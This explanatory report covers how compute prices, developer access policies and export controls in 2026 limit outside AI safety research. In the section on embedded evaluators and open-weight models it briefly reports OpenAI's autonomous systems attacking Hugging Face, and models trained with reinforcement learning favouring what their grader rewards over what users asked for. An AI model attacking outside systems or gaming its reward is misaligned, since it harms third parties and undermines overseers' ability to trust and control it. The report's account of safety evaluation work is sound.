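Limited memory can rule out an experiment even if it needs little computing time. At the usual 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 14 A100s for the same model. Researchers often avoid needing this much memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

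The largest models are harder to run. According to Stanford HAI, reported parameter counts for frontier models have stayed near a trillion for three years. An open-weight model of that size would need 25 A100s across four servers just to run. In the 2024 survey, 41 percent of academics said that their cluster could not run one job across several servers. Compressing the model to 1 byte per parameter would halve the memory needed but could change the behavior under study.

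One server with eight Nvidia B300s could hold the whole model, but renting it would cost about $75 an hour at November's median on-demand price. So older chips, which avoided most of the autumn price increase, are a poor substitute for researchers who want to study the inner workings of the largest open models.

### What a doubled price would stop

The table applies November's median on-demand price for an A100, $1.94 an hour, to the five experiments that need chips.

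| Experiment | A100-hours | Cost at $1.94 an hour | Cost at twice the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a 70-billion-parameter model over a billion tokens | 420 | $810 | $1,600 |
| 50 fine-tuning runs on a 70-billion-parameter model | 630 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| 30 models of 160 million parameters, from scratch | 10,100 | $19,600 | $39,100 |
| One model of 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch | 14,800 | $28,700 | $57,400 |
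| Reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model | 26,800 | $51,900 | $103,800 |

These are the costs of a plan that works the first time. Debugging and failed runs could easily multiply them.

If the price of compute doubled, a team with a $30,000 compute budget could still easily afford the recording and fine-tuning experiments. It could train 23 small models instead of 30, which would weaken the evidence without ending the project. It could no longer afford the full training run for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and a partial run would not be an adequate substitute. The team could switch to the 2.8-billion-parameter version for about $26,000, but would miss any trait that appears only in larger models. The reinforcement learning experiment was too expensive even before the price doubled.

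A higher price therefore most affects experiments that can't be made smaller and that a team could only just afford. Cheap experiments continue, and the most expensive ones were already limited to companies and a few well-funded groups. Minimum rental periods can change this, because a team that needs 630 GPU-hours but has to rent eight chips for a year would pay for 70,080.

The cost of testing a model through an API depends on token prices instead. If token prices doubled, the 1,000-question test would rise from $200 to $400, and few researchers would cancel it, but the agent test would rise from $20,000 to $40,000 and exceed the team's budget. In 2026, token prices fell while chip rents rose, so testing commercial models probably became cheaper during the shortage.

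In the 123 days of a median project, a group that owns four A100s could run the recording and fine-tuning experiments and, with little time to spare, train the 30 small models. The reinforcement learning experiment would take about nine months, even if the group found a way to fit the training into memory. Because the group owns its chips, a doubling of rental prices wouldn't immediately change any of this.

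### What safety researchers say about their limits

Direct testimony from outside safety researchers is scarce. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which lends them chips for free, says in *Compute Cluster* that large models are expensive and cumbersome to run, so many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety work. The center deals with such researchers directly, but it also has a reason to stress the need for its program.

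In the 2022 survey of AI researchers in general, one respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for "limited experiments" when a lack of compute had limited the experiments. A study small enough to run on the compute a researcher has may therefore fail to persuade other scientists.

Independent researchers are probably more exposed to a shortage than academics. They have no campus cluster, and few can keep a server busy enough to justify buying one. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, one participant argued that people who train models are nearly always better off renting than buying. Another participant, from the research group EleutherAI, said the group had plenty of compute and invited safety researchers who were short of it to get in touch. A contact like that could matter more to an independent researcher than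 the market price of compute.

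## Access to the models themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outside researchers can't examine the models' internals no matter how many chips they have. The companies also decide who can use a new model first and which safeguards stay on. In 2026, the companies and the U.S. government restricted several leading models, mainly because they feared misuse. The compute shortage seems to have been a much smaller factor.

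### What each level of access reveals

Anyone can pay to send prompts to a public model. Other kinds of research need more from the developer.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Send prompts and read the answers | How the finished product behaves and which attacks get past its safeguards |
| Extended API | Turn off safeguards, read the model's raw reasoning or see the probability of each possible next token | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and how likely a rare answer is |
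| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Whether a little training brings out hidden abilities or undoes safe behavior |
| Internal activations | Record and alter the activity inside the model | Which parts of that activity lead to a behavior |
| Full weights | Do all of this on their own machines | All of the above, in experiments that others can repeat on the same model years later |

Researchers can need far less testing if they can see a model's token probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. At 2,000 tokens per attempt, that is 60 million tokens, or $600 at $10 per million. If the API returned token probabilities, the researcher could calculate the chance of a short, known answer from a single request, at least when the model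 answers without reasoning first.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that rate limits on a public API may also rule out that many attempts, and that safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. For example, Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organizations can use the same model with fewer restrictions as Mythos 5.2. If a researcher sees Fable 5.2 fail at a biology task, the cause may be a safeguard rather than a lack of ability.

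Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even extensive testing by prompt is too weak, and that auditors also need to work with a model's internals. With that access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model toward a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can also expose a dangerous ability that the model never shows in response to prompts.

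*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the model. Query-only audits show how the system actually behaves, and auditors can use the same methods on any model. A single prompt can prove that a model is able to give a dangerous answer, but no number of safe answers can rule that out.

Developers have reasons to limit deeper access. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who learns to get around the safeguards could leak the method. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks with practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Companies can also let researchers run some experiments on a model's internals through an API without handing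 over the weights.

Evaluators also need enough time with a model. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but evaluators often get only days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run tests they have already prepared, but hardly enough to design new ones in response to what they find.

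### Prices and limits during the shortage

A laboratory short of compute can raise its API prices, tighten usage limits or reserve capacity for its largest customers. There is little sign that higher prices shut researchers out in 2026, because a price war between laboratories made tokens cheaper.

Even Anthropic's most restricted models have become cheaper. In April, its partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, which is 68 percent less. Customers still have to pass Anthropic's vetting to use the model, and those who pass can pay twice as much for faster answers.

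OpenAI also expanded free access during the shortage. In July it began offering its leading models to academics, first to 10,000 people and eventually to 100,000, as part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). OpenAI therefore probably had some compute to spare, although the slow rollout limits how much it has to provide at once.

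A national construction ban could change these incentives. A laboratory that moved chips from serving users to research could cut off free users first without losing revenue, so researchers who depend on donated credits could lose access before paying customers do.

### Models held back for security

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but released it only to selected partners through a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

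Most outside researchers could only read about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing its abilities, the company's first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic first gave access to 12 founding organizations and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure, by Claude Fast's count. It later extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries.

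The choice of partners suggests that security was the main reason for the limited release. A company rationing scarce compute would probably favor its most profitable customers. Anthropic and Amazon instead gave priority to open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Partners were also using the model on a large scale within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Compute may still have played some part, since serving a few dozen organizations takes far fewer chips than serving the public, and the release came during the spring shortage.

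In June, the U.S. government began to decide who could use new models. Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26 the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". But in mid-July the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

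These restrictions affected some researchers more than others. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in partnership with OpenAI and dates its evaluation June 26, the day OpenAI announced the limited release. Academics had to wait, but probably not for long. The free program OpenAI opened on July 29 includes the GPT-5.6 models, according to OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers*.

In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Nationality may have been a factor, since only American organizations could use Mythos 5.1 around then, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one. More chips would not have given the institute access to the models.

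Anthropic went further on November 30, when it paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company wants to make its models harder to misuse first, according to AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026). In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei said he might extend the six-week delay to the company's next model if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

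The release pause has little effect on outside researchers at first, because Anthropic's existing models remain available. If Anthropic develops stronger models during the pause, outside researchers will fall further behind the company's own staff and the evaluators it invites in. Building more data centers would not end the pause, because Anthropic is waiting for better safeguards.

### Free programs for researchers

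The largest free programs help scientists use AI in their own fields. OpenAI and Anthropic also give API credits to people who study AI itself.

| Program | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (OpenAI) | Scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected institutions | Free use of OpenAI's frontier models |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists (Anthropic) | Eligible scientists, with up to 25 lab members | One free year |
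| Researcher Access Program (OpenAI) | People studying responsible deployment, AI risks or effects on society | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months |
| External Researcher Access Program (Anthropic) | People working on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Free API credits |

OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) says the benefits of AI shouldn't be concentrated "in a few companies and well-resourced labs". The company's academic program could help, because a chemist who gets a free subscription can use a frontier model without a large grant. But someone who wants to run thousands of automated tests needs API credits instead.

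OpenAI caps its safety credits at $1,000, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. That would pay for five of the 1,000-question tests priced earlier at $10 per million tokens, or only a twentieth of the $20,000 agent test. OpenAI particularly wants to support people with limited money and institutional resources, who are least able to pay the rest. The credits also work only with public models, so researchers can't use them to examine a model before its release.

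Safety research can also put a researcher's access at risk. A team that repeatedly asks for dangerous instructions to test whether the model refuses may look much like an attacker. OpenAI's usage policy still applies to people in the program, and its FAQ includes an entry for researchers who think their work got their account banned.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* invites alignment researchers to apply but notes that anyone can open a paid API account without applying. The program's credits therefore make research cheaper but don't give researchers more access to the model. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic has verification programs for security teams and life scientists, but neither is designed for people studying the model's own alignment.

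The companies also choose which projects to support. Anthropic picks the winners of a separate science credits program "in its sole discretion". A company could favor research that suits it, although a researcher it turned down could still pay for the public API.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A few organizations get much deeper access, with limits on what they can publish. In February and March 2026, four AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

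In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testers need to be present during development. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose long before the final version of a model existed, so a test just before release could not have caught it. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it.

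After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, has published the terms of its access to OpenAI's models in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI had to approve the staff members. It covers compute costs but doesn't pay Transluce for its work.

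Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found one of those models deceptive, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings. Transluce can still disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

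Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In the pilot, six Apollo staff are due to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them. By December 4, Apollo had already used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might not be able to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

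Other researchers had expected more from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the evaluators credible and their work valuable but agrees that their access falls short of the promise.

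*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early disclosure can help attackers. It is harder to justify for findings that nobody could exploit, such as evidence that a company's own safety tests are weak.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to make them part of frontier AI development. For now, each laboratory chooses its own evaluators, and a university group that isn't invited can't pay for the same access.

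### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who work on open-weight models don't need the developer's permission. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without the companies' involvement, but it evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A developer can't switch off a downloaded model or demand changes to a paper about it.

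DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. This is DeepSeek's estimate of its own model, and much stronger closed models have come out since. The comparison also leaves out models that American laboratories use internally but haven't released.

If a group starts a typical four-month project with a model that is three to six months behind the frontier, and the frontier keeps moving, the model will be seven to ten months behind when the project ends.

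For many safety questions, this delay does little harm. Researchers can still test their methods on models with planted flaws, measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's safeguards, or compare attacks that use the model's internals with attacks that use only prompts. Much of the evidence that deeper access improves safety testing comes from open-weight models. The results may not carry over to every closed model, but they can show which methods are worth trying there.

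Other questions are about a particular model or company. Researchers can't use an open-weight model to find out whether the safeguards on Fable 5.2 will hold or whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a model that tried to escape control. They also can't use a weaker model to find out exactly what Mythos 5.2 can do to a computer network. They can extrapolate from a trend across several open models, but they would miss an ability that appears suddenly in a stronger model.

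Some questions also require versions of a model from different stages of training. Working with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favor what their grader would reward over what users asked for. Outsiders could try to reproduce the effect by training an open-weight model, but reinforcement learning on a large model is among the most expensive experiments they could run. A compute shortage would make this substitute harder to afford, although it isn't why outsiders lack access to OpenAI's own models.

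Restrictions on closed models have pushed some researchers toward open ones. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes cybersecurity researchers leaving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because safeguards meant to stop hackers also block legitimate work. Some are moving to Chinese models, whose supply depends partly on American export controls.

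## What export controls do to access across borders

American export controls are the longest-running attempt to limit AI by limiting compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese laboratories were only months behind the American leaders in 2026, partly because they could rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes it harder for them to rent those chips, and may also make it harder for universities in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil to buy their own.

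### The first chip rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to China. It also restricted exports of the machines used to make such chips. The license requirement depended on the destination, so a supplier needed a license to sell to a Chinese university as well as to a military laboratory.

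A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the technical limits and added more countries. It also required licenses for sales anywhere in the world to buyers based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having its chips delivered to Singapore. In December 2024, the bureau extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

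The rules compare chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits in each number**

Data center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled class. An A100 does about 310 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 4,960 (310 × 16), just above the limit. An H100's TPP is about 15,800. The controls therefore cover the older chips that many academics use as well as the newest ones.

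The embargoed group includes some very poor countries. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists Haiti, Lebanon, Somalia and Zimbabwe alongside China, Russia and Iran. A university in Beirut faces some of the same restrictions as one in Beijing, although Lebanon is unlikely to build a frontier model.

### The Diffusion Rule

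The Biden administration proposed a much broader system in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, required a license for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world but exempted most low-risk sales. Buyers based in the United States and 18 allied countries could generally keep buying chips without a license. China and other embargoed countries stayed under the existing strict rules. All other countries received quotas.

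| Buyer outside the allied and embargoed countries | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any single buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| A country with a security agreement with the United States | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| An approved data center company, per country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

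The small-order exception would have covered almost any university. Each year, a university in Brazil or India could have bought, without a license, a larger cluster than the one at Harvard's Kempner Institute, and the purchase would not have counted toward the national quota. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations.

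The exception depended on the size of the order, not the buyer's line of work, so a startup could use it too. The buyer had to certify that it was under the annual limit, and the exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, so a university that bought its servers through a local distributor could not have used the exception.

The bureau designed the quotas to keep large buyers' computing clusters behind the frontier. It set the limits for approved companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. A national quota of 50,000 H100s was about one thirty-fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The rule required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models. It put no new limits on API access.

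The Diffusion Rule would have restricted large buyers and mostly left small ones alone, whereas a shortage usually hurts small buyers most. Among large buyers, it would have favored companies from the United States and allied countries. An approved cloud company could have put up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI compute in any one country subject to a quota. For a hyperscaler, that could have been far more than the country's own companies could buy. Local researchers might have been able to rent plenty of chips, but mostly from foreign owners.

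Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how the quotas would work in practice.

### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left companies unsure which older restrictions still applied. Quartz (2026) describes a loophole that Chinese companies may have used to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security clarified on May 31, 2026 that these sales had needed a license since 2023.

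The administration also allowed some direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused license applications for these sales until January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips. These include Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips. The supply condition protects American buyers from losing chips to China during a shortage, but the largest American companies could still outbid universities for them.

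### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them.

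Compute counts as significant above a total TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting chips among several buildings.

An academic project on eight H100s would use about 1 percent of the threshold, so a Chinese university could still rent chips for small experiments without bringing a data center under the rule. But the limit appears to apply to the total that a data center supplies to customers from the embargoed group. If so, a data center that also serves a large Chinese company might need a license to keep the university as a customer, or might stop serving Chinese customers altogether.

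The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. This exemption is most useful to large internet companies, which might move recommendation work to rented chips abroad and free their chips in China for training models. Chinese universities have no similar exemption for research.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-based companies are exempt if they or their suppliers file the required reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

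A university in one of these five countries is probably worse off than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule. The November rule formally repealed most of that rule, including several license exceptions. The main surviving exception that Morrison Foerster describes is for chip manufacturing, so the small-order exception seems to be gone. A Malaysian university buying one server with eight H100s would probably need a license, while an American cloud company could fill a data center nearby without one. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still add an exemption for small buyers.

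### How far Chinese laboratories trail

The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank for most of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent.

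Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary more when given in months. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that when the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts said the gap could narrow to weeks. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the best American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that by late November, Chinese models were at risk of falling up to nine months behind.

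The gap looked much wider by early December. On an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. But the company had redesigned the index in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. The new version includes harder software and science tasks and more questions that developers can't see in advance. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) thinks the redesign may have exposed a gap that older tests missed.

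The November rule can't explain much of this gap, because it had been in force for less than three weeks and existing overseas suppliers still had until February to get a license. The earlier estimates also don't show how much the controls slowed China, because nobody knows how far behind its laboratories would have been with unlimited chips.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese laboratories used American chips in the years before November 2026, so that period does not show what China could do without them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew attention to the laboratories' use of Nvidia chips abroad, and that by August an American agency was mapping how the laboratories legally rented those chips.

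Other chips probably entered China illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated in December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up there. That much power would run about 720,000 GB300s at the power use per chip implied by the largest rental deals, though the actual chips would have been a mix of types.

Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the difference is innocent, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product first. A server made in Taiwan that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures for trade between the two. The figures also include ordinary servers that China can buy legally.

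The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. SemiAnalysis bases its 1.5-gigawatt estimate partly on private data, so outsiders can't fully check it.

Both routes were already narrowing before the November rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51 percent for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million.

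Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that the controls can slow a leading Chinese laboratory, but it is a forecast from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot might still get licensed compute or find suppliers below the threshold. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

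### How much distillation explains

Chinese laboratories have also made up for scarce chips by distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. How much this helped is unclear. According to The Business Times, efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent distillation have slowed Chinese AI development. This suggests that Chinese laboratories relied on it.

Qi lists distillation as one of several factors but gives more credit to efficient engineering. Qi says Chinese companies came close to the leading models by improving their algorithms, the design of their models and the software that runs them. Bloomberg Intelligence also describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach, one that may somewhat reduce performance.

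The recent experience of Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, suggests that distillation matters. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the project said the release was delayed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their safeguards against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times as large. If that claim holds up, it supports the argument about efficiency.

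A laboratory that uses distillation still needs chips to train its own model, but it can skip many experiments and get training data that would be expensive to produce. It also needs someone else to build a better model first, so distillation is more useful for keeping up than for taking the lead.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how American companies and the U.S. government are now limiting distillation and remote compute at the same time. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused the slowdown.

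### Who gets scarce chips in China

The evidence does not show whether China's largest companies took chips that universities and startups would otherwise have used. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), a blog post about a Reuters story, reports that a major cloud provider discussed reserving overseas capacity before the rules tightened, and that smaller AI laboratories were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. The story relies on three unnamed people and doesn't establish who got the chips.

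Large companies have some advantages because they can set up foreign subsidiaries, hire export lawyers and sign long contracts. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. University departments would struggle to arrange anything similar, and few could pay $2.8 million for a rack on the black market even if they were willing to break the law.

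Moonshot trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which shows that scarcity did not shut out every startup. But a startup that can train a model that large is not a typical small buyer, and its success doesn't show how universities fared. Settling that question would require public data on academic compute in China, comparable to the surveys of American researchers.

### Researchers in other countries

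Most countries had little AI compute of their own even without strict controls. University of Oxford researchers found AI data centers in only 32 countries, according to figures published by The New York Times in June 2025. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations could use for AI work. Researchers elsewhere often have to rent chips abroad or use foreign-owned machines in their own country.

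American export controls can't be the main cause of this pattern. A country with no AI data centers was far below a quota of 50,000 chips, and the United States never enforced the quotas. Money, electricity and local demand probably matter more. The Oxford map shows where commercial AI compute is, but it leaves out smaller university machines, so it doesn't show whether a researcher has a few GPUs.

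The November rule has more immediate effects in Southeast Asia. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four countries there where shipments now need a license. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers that they couldn't ship servers the customers had already ordered, and banks put some data center loans on hold. A local university that was waiting for a server could lose it because of a policy aimed at Chinese companies.

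Renters of AI chips may pay less for a while. The Business Times reported that the hourly price of a B300 on one index fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, as Asian data centers looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The lower prices could be short-lived if builders cancel new sites because they can't get chips or loans.

### Fewer new open-weight models

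The controls could also affect researchers who have never tried to buy a restricted chip. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so if the controls slow releases in China, safety researchers everywhere would have to study older models.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's models are 4 months behind the frontier at release. If it releases a model every 6 months, its newest model is 7 months behind on average and 10 months behind just before the next release. If it releases one every 12 months, those figures rise to 10 and 16 months. The average lag grows by only 3 months, provided each new model is still just 4 months behind at release. Researchers lose more if weaker hardware or less distillation also makes the models worse.

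The delay would be most serious for studies of new abilities. For example, older open models may not be able to work on their own for many hours, so a group couldn't use them to study how models behave when working alone for that long.

Newer models are also harder to study. At 2 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes and would need about 70 A100s. It would also fit on three servers with eight B300s each, which would cost about $224 an hour at November's median on-demand price. Few university groups could work with the full model for long. A slowdown in Chinese releases therefore hurts better-funded outside groups the most, because groups with four GPUs would mostly work on smaller models anyway.

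It is unclear whether scarce compute makes a laboratory more or less likely to publish its model weights. A laboratory with too few chips to serve its customers has a reason to publish, because other companies can then run the model on their own machines. But if each model becomes more expensive to produce, the laboratory may want to keep it private and charge for access. American and European developers could reduce dependence on China by releasing stronger open models.

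### The security case

The controls are meant to protect US national security, and equal access for researchers is at most a secondary aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in its legal explanation of the November rule that advanced models could help hostile governments develop weapons of mass destruction, break into computer networks and spread disinformation. The 2022 controls were also a response to China's use of AI for surveillance and military planning.

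The bureau gave China no small-order exception because it concluded that even small numbers of advanced chips could help military and intelligence services there, whereas in most other countries only large clusters were a concern. A university exemption for China would also be hard to police, since an American supplier can't easily see what a Chinese laboratory does with its chips.

Delaying a rival by a few months can be useful if others use the time well. If export controls delay an open-weight model with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, they give software companies more time to repair vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's limited release did. But outside researchers also have to wait longer for a model they can examine.

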